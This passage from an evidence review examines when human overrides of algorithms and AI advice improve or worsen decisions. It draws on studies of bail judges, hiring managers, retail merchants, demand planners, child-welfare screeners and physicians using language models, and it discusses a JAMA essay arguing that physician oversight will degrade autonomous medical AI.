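| Comparison with a more sophisticated machine-learning algorithm | 95% | 6.0 |

The 2.4 points are a 15% increase on the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The 90% and 10% are estimates for the whole group that allow for luck, since most judges had too few cases to be rated reliably as individuals. Angelova and colleagues repeat both figures in the abstract of the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. The more detailed figures here are from their 2023 working paper.

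These results depend heavily on the method. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the extended lines with the extreme assumptions that either every detained defendant would have committed misconduct or none would, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

### How far to trust the comparison with chance

The most quoted finding, that most judges could have done better by flipping a coin, is also the least secure. Its standard error is 14.1, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The finding also implies, oddly, that judges detained people who were much safer than those they released. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released.

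The 9% figure is hard to reconcile with how the judges treated the scores. They released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 54% of the others. The scores do predict misconduct, since released defendants with a detention recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit it than other released defendants. If the detained defendants had behaved like released defendants with the same recommendation, about 21% of them would have committed misconduct, and the judges as a group would have done better than chance. The judges could have made systematic errors that would make the 9% figure correct, but the 14.7% estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, which is nearly enough to raise the 9% to 21%.

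The comparison with the algorithm is more reliable because it depends mainly on defendants with lower scores. The judges released most of them, so fewer outcomes have to be estimated. Under the same rough assumption about detained defendants, the judges' misconduct rate is still about 1.5 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

Angelova and colleagues also note that releasing everyone would have produced a lower misconduct rate among released defendants than the judges achieved. But the number committing misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 per 100 people arrested, because more people would have been free to do so. Whether releasing everyone is worth this increase depends on the value of keeping people out of jail, which they put at $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits for about 1,950 more people released. Automating decisions at the judges' existing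 release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year, which they value at $2.8 million.

### What the better judges did differently

Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise), so the differences between judges weren't mostly luck. To find out why judges differed, Angelova and colleagues put those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm into a low-skill group and everyone else into a high-skill group. Compared with the algorithm, the low-skill judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the high-skill judges lowered it by 1.5.

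That cut-off is generous, since a judge with an 85% chance of being worse than the algorithm still counts as high-skill. The averages suggest that this group heard roughly a fifth of all cases. Sorting judges by their results and then comparing those results also exaggerates the gap between the groups, so the differences in how the groups behaved are more interesting than the gap.

High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same risk scores. They also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest. The difference between them seems to have come from private information, which the algorithm did not have. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's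 facts, then compared the real judges with their imitations. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, so what they added was useful, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs.

The reports contained much of this extra information, so researchers can see how the judges used it. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with a violent crime against an adult, or flagged by a pretrial officer as a possible danger, although both facts predicted misconduct. They also set cash bail 9.9 points more often. High-skill judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment, supervision or an order to stay away from the victim.

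If release conditions such as supervision or treatment prevent misconduct, some of the high-skill judges' advantage came from managing defendants better after release, not from better predicting who was safe to release. Angelova and colleagues treat the decision as a choice between release and detention, so their analysis does not rule this out.

Another difference was how the judges reacted to irrelevant news. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. That judge was generally not the one who had released the person, and the crime had almost no bearing on the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, the release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. Nearly all of the drop was among people the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released barely changed. The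 release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 for white defendants. It then returned to normal.

Low-skill judges cut their release rate by 5.6 points after such a case, while high-skill judges hardly changed theirs. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is only suggestive. But it fits the other evidence that many harmful overrides come from inconsistency, since a detained defendant could have been released if the hearing had been a few days earlier.

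Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not significantly predict whether a judge was in the high-skill group. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, which made a judge 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in that group (standard error 11.8). With that many characteristics tested, one could easily reach significance by chance. A court could not have used the judges' backgrounds to tell whose overrides to trust.

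Greater scrutiny did not seem to help either. In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed.

### A randomized trial in which the score was no better

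Researchers can avoid much of the missing-outcome problem by randomly assigning which cases come with a recommendation. Suppose judges decide 1,000 cases with a score and 1,000 without it, and that *m* defendants in each group would commit misconduct if released. Nobody knows *m*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. With the score, the judges detain 200 people, and 120 of those released commit misconduct, so the judges detained *m* − 120 people who would have committed misconduct and 320 − *m* who wouldn't. Without the score, they detain 180, and 130 of those released commit misconduct, which gives *m* − 130 and 310 − *m*. Subtracting the second pair of figures from the first removes *m* and shows that the score led judges to detain 10 more people who would have committed misconduct and 10 more who wouldn't.

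Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the first randomized field trial of a pretrial score, with 1,891 cases. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors and is used in several parts of the United States. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. These judges made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who did not see it, and the results were similar across gender and race.

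Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and others then compared the decisions of judges who had not seen the score with the score's own recommendations. The score made more errors, mainly by recommending cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Judges who saw the score did about as well as those who didn't, so their overrides probably prevented a loss of accuracy. The trial didn't test this directly, and finding no significant difference between the two groups of judges doesn't rule out a small one.

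This result does not necessarily contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as they stood, so an algorithm that ranks people well by risk but recommends cash bail too readily does badly. Angelova and colleagues removed that kind of error by matching release rates. The algorithms also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times, while courts in many places use the Public Safety Assessment.

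Accuracy is even harder to measure in sentencing, because judges may legitimately weigh punishment and deterrence as well as risk. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a Virginia programme that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges departed from the advice in predictable ways, giving Black offenders longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the advice would have reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether those overrides did harm depends on what sentences are for, so it can't be assessed by accuracy alone.

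### Managers who hired against a test

Employers also can't see how the applicants they reject would have performed, and they don't assign applicants to managers at random. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) looked for a way around these problems at 15 firms that employed people in similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The median worker stayed only 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so length of stay was a sensible measure of a good hire.

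The firms had introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could ignore it. After a location adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer than before, controlling for other differences. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

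Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with those applicants. If 6 greens and 4 yellows apply for 3 jobs and the manager hires 2 greens and 1 yellow, the yellow was hired ahead of 4 greens, which makes 4 exceptions. Hiring 3 yellows would have made 18, so the exception rate is 4/18, or 22%. The average across the roughly 3,700 groups of applicants in the data was also 22%.

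Hoffman and colleagues tested managers' judgment by comparing those who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations with those who made fewer. More exceptions should lead to better hires if managers make them only when they know something good about an applicant that the test missed, and to worse hires if managers are biased or mistaken. The results fit the second case, since among managers at the same location, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner.

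Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions went with higher productivity, which might have made up for hires leaving sooner. They had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires.

The main weakness is that the data recorded hires but not job offers. If green applicants turned down a manager's offers and she then hired a yellow one, she seems to have overridden the test even though she followed its recommendation. A location with unattractive jobs could have many such refusals and also lose workers quickly. Comparing managers within the same location partly addresses this, but exceptions weren't assigned to managers at random. The study also compared managers who made many exceptions with those who made few, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. A manager's first exception, for the one outstanding yellow applicant, may well have been a good one.

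The data also cannot separate bias from error. A recruiter who favors applicants with the same hobbies and a recruiter who overrates her skill at reading people in interviews could produce the same pattern of exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues' model includes overconfidence as one possible source of bad exceptions, but they had no measure of the managers' confidence.

### Merchants and the age of a product

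A retailer can use its sales figures to check whether an override worked, and it can let managers override in some cases and not others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts, where merchants could override the decisions of a data-driven tool.

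Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products.

A likely reason is that the tool learns from past sales, and a new product has few of them. A merchant may know that a car model is getting old enough to need a certain part, and that demand is about to rise. When a part has sold steadily for years, the tool has plenty of data and the merchant has little to add. The experiment covered one company, and it shows where overrides raised profit but not what the merchants knew. Profit also doesn't directly measure whose prediction was closer, because an empty shelf and an unsold part have different costs.

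### Forecasts of demand

Companies that make or distribute goods often use software to forecast sales, and planners then adjust the forecasts by hand. These adjustments are easy to score, because an adjustment helps if actual sales end up closer to the new figure than to the old one. If the software forecasts 100 units and a planner raises this to 130, she improves the forecast only if sales exceed 115, the halfway point. If sales are 120, the error falls from 20 to 10, but if they are 112, it rises from 12 to 18, even though she was right that the forecast was too low.

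The best-known study of forecasters' adjustments to computer forecasts, published in 2009 by Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, covered more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the four, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were more often in the wrong direction.

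The pattern by size makes sense if planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion or the loss of a big customer, and small ones when the number just looks off. A planner who makes many small changes is usually reacting to noise in past sales that the software has already smoothed out. The pattern by direction suggests optimism about sales, though planners who fear running out of a product more than having too much would also push forecasts up. In that case, an upward adjustment may be a sensible stocking decision entered as a forecast. When forecasts and stocking decisions are mixed, it is impossible to tell whether the planner is a poor forecaster.

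The companies in that study used conventional statistical software. Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl published a similar study in 2022 on forecasts that an AI system made for a large retailer. Planners again made more large upward adjustments than large downward ones, though the upward ones were often inaccurate and the downward ones were more accurate. They were still too optimistic, even with a better forecasting system. This study again covered a single company, and planners choose which forecasts to adjust, so the adjusted products may have been unusually hard for anyone to predict.

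### Cases where overriding helped

The clearest example of useful overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused it to show wrong scores for some children. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared staff decisions with both the scores shown and the scores that should have been shown. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

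The staff did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores didn't fit what they had learned from the caller and the family's records. This is strong evidence that experienced people can catch an algorithm's errors in ordinary work, without a researcher planting them. But these errors were unusual, because a faulty input can make a score plainly inconsistent with the file, whereas a system that is working properly mostly errs on cases that look ordinary but turn out not to be. The study also doesn't show that the staff's overrides were right on balance when the scores were correct.

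Columbia Business School describes a study in which Robert Phillips, Garrett van Ryzin and Serdar Simsek examined car loans at a major lender whose local salespeople could depart from the prices headquarters recommended. The salespeople's negotiated prices raised profits by about 10% on average. Because they talked to customers, they could judge how much each one was willing to pay, which a central price list can't reflect. Some of the added profit presumably came from borrowers paying more.

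In that study, headquarters, not an AI system, recommended the prices. A randomized experiment published in 2020 is closer to the question. Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta let some lenders adjust the output of an AI credit model and found that this discretion improved lending results.

Managers can also set prices out of habit. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a field experiment at a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers did not use this freedom for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Managers responding to local conditions would probably have raised some prices and lowered others.

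### What separated the useful overrides from the harmful ones

When overriding helped, the person usually had information about something the system handled badly. The hotline staff had the caller's account when the score was wrong. Merchants did better than the tool on products with a short sales history, and salespeople could see the customer in person. Planners' large adjustments probably followed news that had not yet reached the sales data. These cases resemble Meehl's broken-leg example, although the information in most of them was less certain.

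Extra information was not enough, however. The bail judges also knew things the algorithm did not, yet 90% of them did worse. Some of the facts they relied on, such as an out-of-state address, seemed relevant but predicted little. The recruiters met the applicants or read their résumés, but their exceptions were still associated with shorter job stays. The difference may be feedback, one of the two conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an expert's confidence. A salesperson finds out within the hour whether the customer accepts a price, but judges and recruiters never learn what the people they detained or rejected would have done. None of these studies varied feedback, so this explanation is untested.

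Expertise explains little of the pattern. Experience made no detectable difference among the judges, and the same planners who improved some forecasts with large adjustments made others worse with small ones. The judges' reaction to an unrelated violent crime looks more like fear or a vivid memory than overconfidence, and some recruiters may simply have preferred the candidates they hired. Overconfidence could be behind many of the other harmful overrides, but none of these studies recorded how confident people were when they made these decisions, so their results can't confirm it.

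## How experts working with AI compare with the AI alone

Researchers running an experiment usually know the right answer for every case from the start, whereas a court or an employer rarely learns them all. The researchers can therefore measure accuracy in three conditions, or arms: people working alone, people working with the AI, and the AI alone.

Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people could spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's prediction. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so people's overrides changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. In an experiment of the same design with photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help.

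Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) describe both experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They use "human augmentation" when people do better with AI than without it, and "human–AI synergy" when people with AI do better than either the people or the AI alone. The hotel experiment showed augmentation without synergy, and the bird experiment showed both.

### Why studies leave out the AI alone

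Most studies can't detect a shortfall like the one with hotel reviews because they don't measure the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) collected 451 experiments in which people worked with generative AI, and only 54 (12%) also measured the AI alone.

Researchers often have a reason for leaving out the AI-alone comparison. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question for medicine is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, because regulators require human oversight and hospitals use AI to support decisions. That is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between those two options, and Vaccaro and colleagues also accept it where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. But it can't show whether the physicians' overrides helped, since that depends on how the AI would have scored alone.

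Leaving out the AI-alone arm can also make a body of research look more encouraging than it is. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of them reported benefits for people working with AI. Researchers usually measured these benefits on short tasks, not in patients' health. Physicians working with AI can do better than physicians working alone and still do much worse than the AI alone.

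### The 2024 meta-analysis

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that tested people alone, the AI alone and people working with the AI. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. They put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If people with AI average 70 points, the AI averages 75 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about −0.5.

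| Performance of people with AI | *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| *The same comparison, where people alone were better* | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| *The same comparison, where AI alone was better* | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Campagner and colleagues found the same split across seven clinical tasks. Where the AI was better, its advice raised people's performance by 0.74 over working alone, but they still fell 0.54 short of the AI. This suggests that the advice closed a little more than half of the gap.

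In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task overall are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Another possibility is that people mostly keep their own answers whatever the task, which does little harm when they are the better judge but a lot when the AI is. The meta-analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because few of its experiments recorded people's own answers to each case before they saw the AI's advice.

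Results also depended on the type of task. When people working with AI chose from a fixed set of options, they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive (+0.19), but it came from only 34 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. Explanations of the AI's answer, displays of its confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference. The type of participant might be expected to matter if professionals' overconfidence were the main cause of the shortfall, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to test this well.

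The results also varied widely. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of the variation between them, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular clinic or office. The comparison is also slightly too demanding. Vaccaro and colleagues used either the human alone or the AI alone as the standard, whichever had the higher average in each experiment. When the two are equally good, one will still score higher by chance, which raises the standard. This bias is small in large experiments and is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation.

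### The automated successor

The 2024 analysis mostly covered AI systems that classify or predict. The 2026 analysis, dated 26 October, covers only generative AI, and almost all of its studies are new. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, and they repeat this as new studies appear. The October run included 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes.

People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone (171 effect sizes), people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlier experiments, the difference was −0.20. These figures therefore don't show that the problem has grown since 2024, but it hasn't gone away with generative AI.

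Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the agents in their automated process can miss studies, misread a design or copy the wrong number, and that an early mistake affects everything that follows. In what they call a sanity check, they reviewed 30 papers at each stage themselves. They also had an agent built on a different company's model review random samples. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. However, they note that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

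Vaccaro and colleagues also tested which features of an experiment were associated with better results. Synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task (*p* = 0.031). Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002), which the 2024 analysis had not found. The team tested each feature separately and didn't correct for the number of tests, so a few such results could arise by chance. Features also overlap, since researchers who divide up a task carefully may also be careful in other ways. The team treats these findings as ideas for future experiments.

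Because the review included only peer-reviewed papers in English, many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. Researchers who measure the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't, so the 54 experiments may not represent the other 397.

### Physicians working with language models

The best-known medical example of experts with AI doing worse than the AI alone is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through six written cases, either with GPT-4 or with their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The result is now dated, because GPT-4 was an early model and the physicians were new to it. Nearly a third had never used generative AI, and Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians lacked skill in prompting.

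Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this by changing how physicians worked with the model. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case, list where its answer agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and comment on each diagnosis. The physician could then discuss the case with it. Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, 39 of them still in training. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the others answered first and could then revise.

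*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists Goh's trial and two others with all three arms. In one of the others, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on how to manage patients. In the other, McDuff and colleagues tested 20 physicians on difficult published cases and counted an answer as correct if its top ten diagnoses included the right one. The last column below shows how much of the gap between physicians and AI closed when the physicians had the AI's help.

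| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, diagnosis (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh, management (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff, difficult cases (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Everett, physician answers first (2026) | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett, AI answers first (2026) | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

These shares are approximate, partly because Goh's 2024 scores are medians and Everett's are means. None of the groups did better than the AI alone. In Everett's trial, the difference from the AI alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.20), but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a real shortfall. The difference between the two ways of working was also not significant.

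Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since 2024 to their design, because both trials used the same six cases and scoring, and GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both. That is plausible, but no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4. More practice with generative AI could also have helped, since only 8% of their participants were new to it, compared with 32% in 2024.

The AI's advice sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. One participant caught the AI claiming that a patient had a fever when his temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the AI accepted the correction.

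The AI's diagnoses also depended on whether it or the physician answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the physician's 48% of the time when it saw the physician's answer first, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore that answer. When the AI answered first, the figure was 3%. When the AI repeats a physician's ideas, its agreement is little evidence that those ideas are right.

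Other medical evidence is similar but inconclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* found no significant difference between assisted physicians and the AI alone. The odds ratio was 1.24 in the physicians' favor, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have done much worse or much better than the AI alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that the clinicians did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

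Liu, Zhang and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and the AI alone. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises their results, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside the case than when the clinicians and the AI worked in sequence.

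### The AI alone against physicians

Some studies compare physicians only with the AI and don't test physicians using it. The most prominent is a paper by Brodeur and colleagues, which *Science* published in April 2026. They had posted it in December 2024 as *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, but the published title omits "superhuman". They tested OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, in six experiments with more than 100 physicians.

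The o1 model scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians. On managing patients, it scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. In the most realistic experiment, the model and physicians gave second opinions on 76 emergency department cases. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, the model gave the right or nearly right diagnosis in 67.1% of cases. The physicians did so in 50.0% to 55.3%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The gap between the model and the higher physician figure is nine patients, so chance could account for some of it.

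The model and the physicians saw only text. A physician in an emergency department also sees how ill the patient looks, which could justify overriding a model that lacks this information. Brodeur and colleagues did not test physicians using the model, so their results show that o1 did well on these tasks but not whether a physician checking its answers would have made them better or worse. They called for trials with real patients.

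### The argument that oversight will make AI worse

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House health adviser. The four writers were responding to the view, which they attribute to the physician Robert Wachter, that physicians using AI will provide the best care and that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

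They argue that language models already match or beat physicians at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, making diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They say the gap will widen because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skills. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they argue, it will also be better than physicians with AI, so a physician who checks its work is "likely to worsen rather than improve" it. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously on some medical tasks by 2030.

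Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes several comparisons in which AI outperformed physicians. Physicians rated Google's medical chatbot AMIE above other physicians in 159 simulated consultations. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on 302 of those cases. A Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases.

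These comparisons were not entirely fair to the physicians. In the Google study, they had to talk to patients by text chat, which they were not used to. In the Microsoft study, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2023 randomized trial is stronger because it involved real patients with type 2 diabetes. Patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. But no group had a physician checking the AI's doses, so the trial doesn't test the claim about oversight.

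That claim rests mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, apparently by Liu and colleagues. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the shortfall to algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skills.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion than the one Emanuel and his co-authors draw. People made the final decision in nearly all of the meta-analysis's experiments, so it provides little evidence about a physician who steps in only when something looks badly wrong. By the break-even arithmetic, such a physician could still improve the decisions of an AI far more accurate than she is. But a physician who keeps overriding as often while the AI improves will eventually make its decisions worse, as Emanuel and his co-authors predict.

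Physicians also still know things that models don't. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in which people and AI made different mistakes, and combining their diagnoses gave the most accurate results. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' pooled input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. These results show that the shortfall isn't simply due to physicians having nothing to add, but neither shows that a single physician with the final say would do better than the AI.

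Vaccaro and colleagues also note that keeping people in the process may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

Two of the essay's authors have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai Health and OpenAI. That is a reason to check which studies they chose, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few studies since 2024, including some studies of patients with unusual symptoms. It also accepts that many procedures still need a physician to perform them.

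The American Medical Association published a framework that keeps physicians central to care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians "have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. These points concern what patients want and what a physician's job includes, but they don't address the claim that physicians' corrections will make a superior AI less accurate. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role delays decisions about how to use it and pay for it.

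Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He says decades of attempts to improve hospitals showed that doing better on a measurable step, such as ordering the recommended test, doesn't always make patients healthier. Most studies of medical AI measure such steps. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

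Ranji's example involves clinicians using AI, not AI alone, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians hindered the AI. But the same doubt applies to the essay's claim that AI alone gives better care, because most of the essay's evidence also does not include patient outcomes.

### What a shortfall does not prove

Experts working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone through carelessness as well as overconfidence. The shortfall shows only that their departures from the AI did more harm than good. Suppose an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor who trusts it completely accidentally enters the opposite of its answer on 50 cases, chosen by chance. She loses about 45 correct answers and gains about 5, so accuracy falls from 90% to about 86%. Some of the professors' harmful overrides in Yi and colleagues' ear-disease study look like this kind of inconsistency.

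Scoring methods can also widen the gap. In the trials by Goh and Everett that used the same six cases, the final diagnosis earned at most 2 of 19 points. Most of the rest were for listing findings for and against each possible diagnosis, and a missing answer earned nothing. A physician could accept the AI's diagnosis and still score well below the AI because she typed less in an hour-long session. This may account for part of the 16-point gap in 2024, which people often interpret as physicians ignoring good advice.

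Poor tools may also contribute. In Everett's trial, the AI failed to show its comparison of the two opinions in 10% of cases where the physician answered first. Six of the 43 physicians in that group didn't follow the instructions in at least one case, for example by pasting in the patient's details without their own answer.

A lack of feedback may also play a part, because it makes it hard for experts to judge their own skill. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers as they worked. The combined performance of people and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, was −0.17 without this feedback and +0.12 with it. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference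 between them was tentative.

The gap between experiments with and without feedback was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. No experiment in the set varied only feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. If feedback does help, part of the shortfall comes from experiments that gave people no chance to learn from it.

Laypeople working with an accurate AI also do worse than the AI alone, even on a task where they have no professional pride at stake. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues asked 373 online participants to judge whether people's accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each participant saw predictions from an invented AI. The researchers described it as either 89% or 54% accurate and made its predictions right about that often. The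 90% and 76% given earlier for this experiment are AUCs of 0.90 for the accurate AI and 0.76 for the people who saw its predictions, not shares of correct answers.

Those people had little reason to depart from the AI's predictions, since laypeople are about as accurate as chance at detecting lies. Overconfidence seems to have played a part. Participants who thought they were better than the AI moved further from its predictions, but the correlation was modest (0.34). They also rated themselves after the task, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

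The direction in which participants departed from the AI's judgments suggests another motive. When the accurate AI judged a statement to be a lie, participants moved about 17 points on a 100-point scale toward believing it. When the AI judged a statement to be true, they moved only about 3 points toward disbelief. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest and dislike accusing them of lying, which could lead someone to reject a correct accusation even without thinking they are a better judge than the AI.

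## Rules and designs that limit harmful overrides

A measure that limits overrides raises accuracy only if it prevents more harmful overrides than useful ones, so a lower override rate doesn't by itself show that decisions got better. Measures also address different causes of overrides. Feedback on past cases may help a doctor who overrides the AI because she overrates her own judgment, but it won't help much if she does so because she fears blame.

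### Feedback and training

Organizations can show experts how their past overrides turned out. A radiologist might learn from a monthly report that she overrode the AI 40 times, was right 15 times and rejected a correct answer 25 times. This compares her with the model on the cases where her judgment replaced its answer, so it could correct overplacement, the tendency to overrate one's performance relative to others.

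Researchers have seldom tested any kind of feedback. Berger and colleagues found tentative signs that people do better with AI when they learn the correct answers. They cite a survey of 124 studies of human–AI decisions, only 6 of which gave people those answers. Kovach and colleagues propose experiments that give people feedback on the AI's accuracy, their own accuracy or both, to see whether they learn how reliable each is or keep their old habits.

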